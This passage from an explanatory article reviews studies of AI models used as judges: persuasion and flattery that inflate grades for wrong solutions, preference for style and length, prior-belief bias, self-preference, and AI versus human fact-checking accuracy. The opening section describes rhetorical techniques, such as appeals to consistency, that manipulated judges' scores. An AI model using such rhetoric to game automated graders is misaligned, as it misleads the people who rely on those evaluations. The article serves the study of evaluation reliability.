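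The persuasion technique that worked best was an appeal to consistency, which raised scores by up to 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling one judge to ignore attempts at persuasion helped only partly, and asking it to explain its reasoning often made the problem worse.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges were vulnerable, but the differences between them are large. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, raised its score in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and test. When a solution claimed that most people agreed with it, GPT-4o lowered the score on all six tests. On one test of simple word problems, the same claim led o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, to lower its scores by 18%. Both models seem to have counted some of the rhetoric against the solutions.

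The scores these wrong solutions received without any rhetoric are more worrying than the extra 0.2 points for flattery. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them an average of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the test, and GPT-4o gave them 2.6 to 3.3. Some partial credit is reasonable, since many of the solutions contained a single mistake, but 4 out of 5 is too high for a wrong solution.

Formatting affects AI judges too. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges prioritized style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Soumik tested five models in *Judging the Judges* and found that their preference for one style over another, usually for Markdown over plain prose, was much stronger than any preference for the first or second answer. Gemini and Llama models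 preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had little preference either way.

Adjusting the judging procedure reduced these biases for some models, and the best method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference judgments by 11.5 percentage points. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google published its own advice on auditing AI judges.

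AI judges' prior beliefs about a subject can also bias their ratings. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were, regardless of whether the models agreed with them. The models gave higher scores to bare assertions that matched beliefs learned in training than to well-made arguments for the opposite view.

This is almost the reverse of the persuasion confound, because the models' beliefs about what was correct influenced their judgments of persuasiveness. Such beliefs could help a model judge factual accuracy, but they become a problem when they are wrong and an answer presents good evidence against them.

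### Do AI judges prefer their own answers?

In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model as judge would choose them 68% of the time. A leaderboard that used one company's model as its only judge could therefore favor that company.

But comparison with human votes can't show that the judge is wrong. A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better and people didn't notice. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that the usual measures mix up self-preference with answer quality. They add trusted "gold" judgments of quality to separate the two.

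Self-preference can also appear when a judge is merely confused. A model that gets a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, and may choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by checking how the same judge votes when another model's answer replaces its own. Under this fairly strict test, 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier work remained statistically significant, which leaves about half of the earlier evidence in doubt.

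*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that model judges only slightly preferred stories by models from their own family. Stories have no correct answer, so we can't infer much from this about factual questions.

### Are models better fact-checkers than people?

When Arena introduced its factuality ranking, it argued that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. Its announcement gave no figures, but other studies offer some support. The search-based checker that Findeis and colleagues built from 2024 models was slightly more accurate than non-expert annotators. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without these personas.

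In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models chose the true statement about a technology 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. The human judges' accuracy was always well below that, though the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, made no clear difference to the other four, and reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Arguments may add little when a model can already identify the true statement, and may lead a weaker model to abandon a correct answer.

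In 2024, by contrast, people judged debates better than AI models did. The change since then makes Arena's claim plausible for the kinds of facts a model knows or can look up. But a model that simply reads a whole answer may still judge it poorly, since most of the biases described above appeared when AI judges did just that.

An AI judge can also do things that few raters have time for, such as running code or using an application. Arena's Interaction-as-a-Judge, introduced in November 2026, has AI agents operate an application to evaluate it. Arena trained a model using only these evaluations as the reward, and the model's preference score rose by 50 points on Arena's scale. This is the coaching check in reverse, because the training rewarded how applications worked in use and the preference score also rose.
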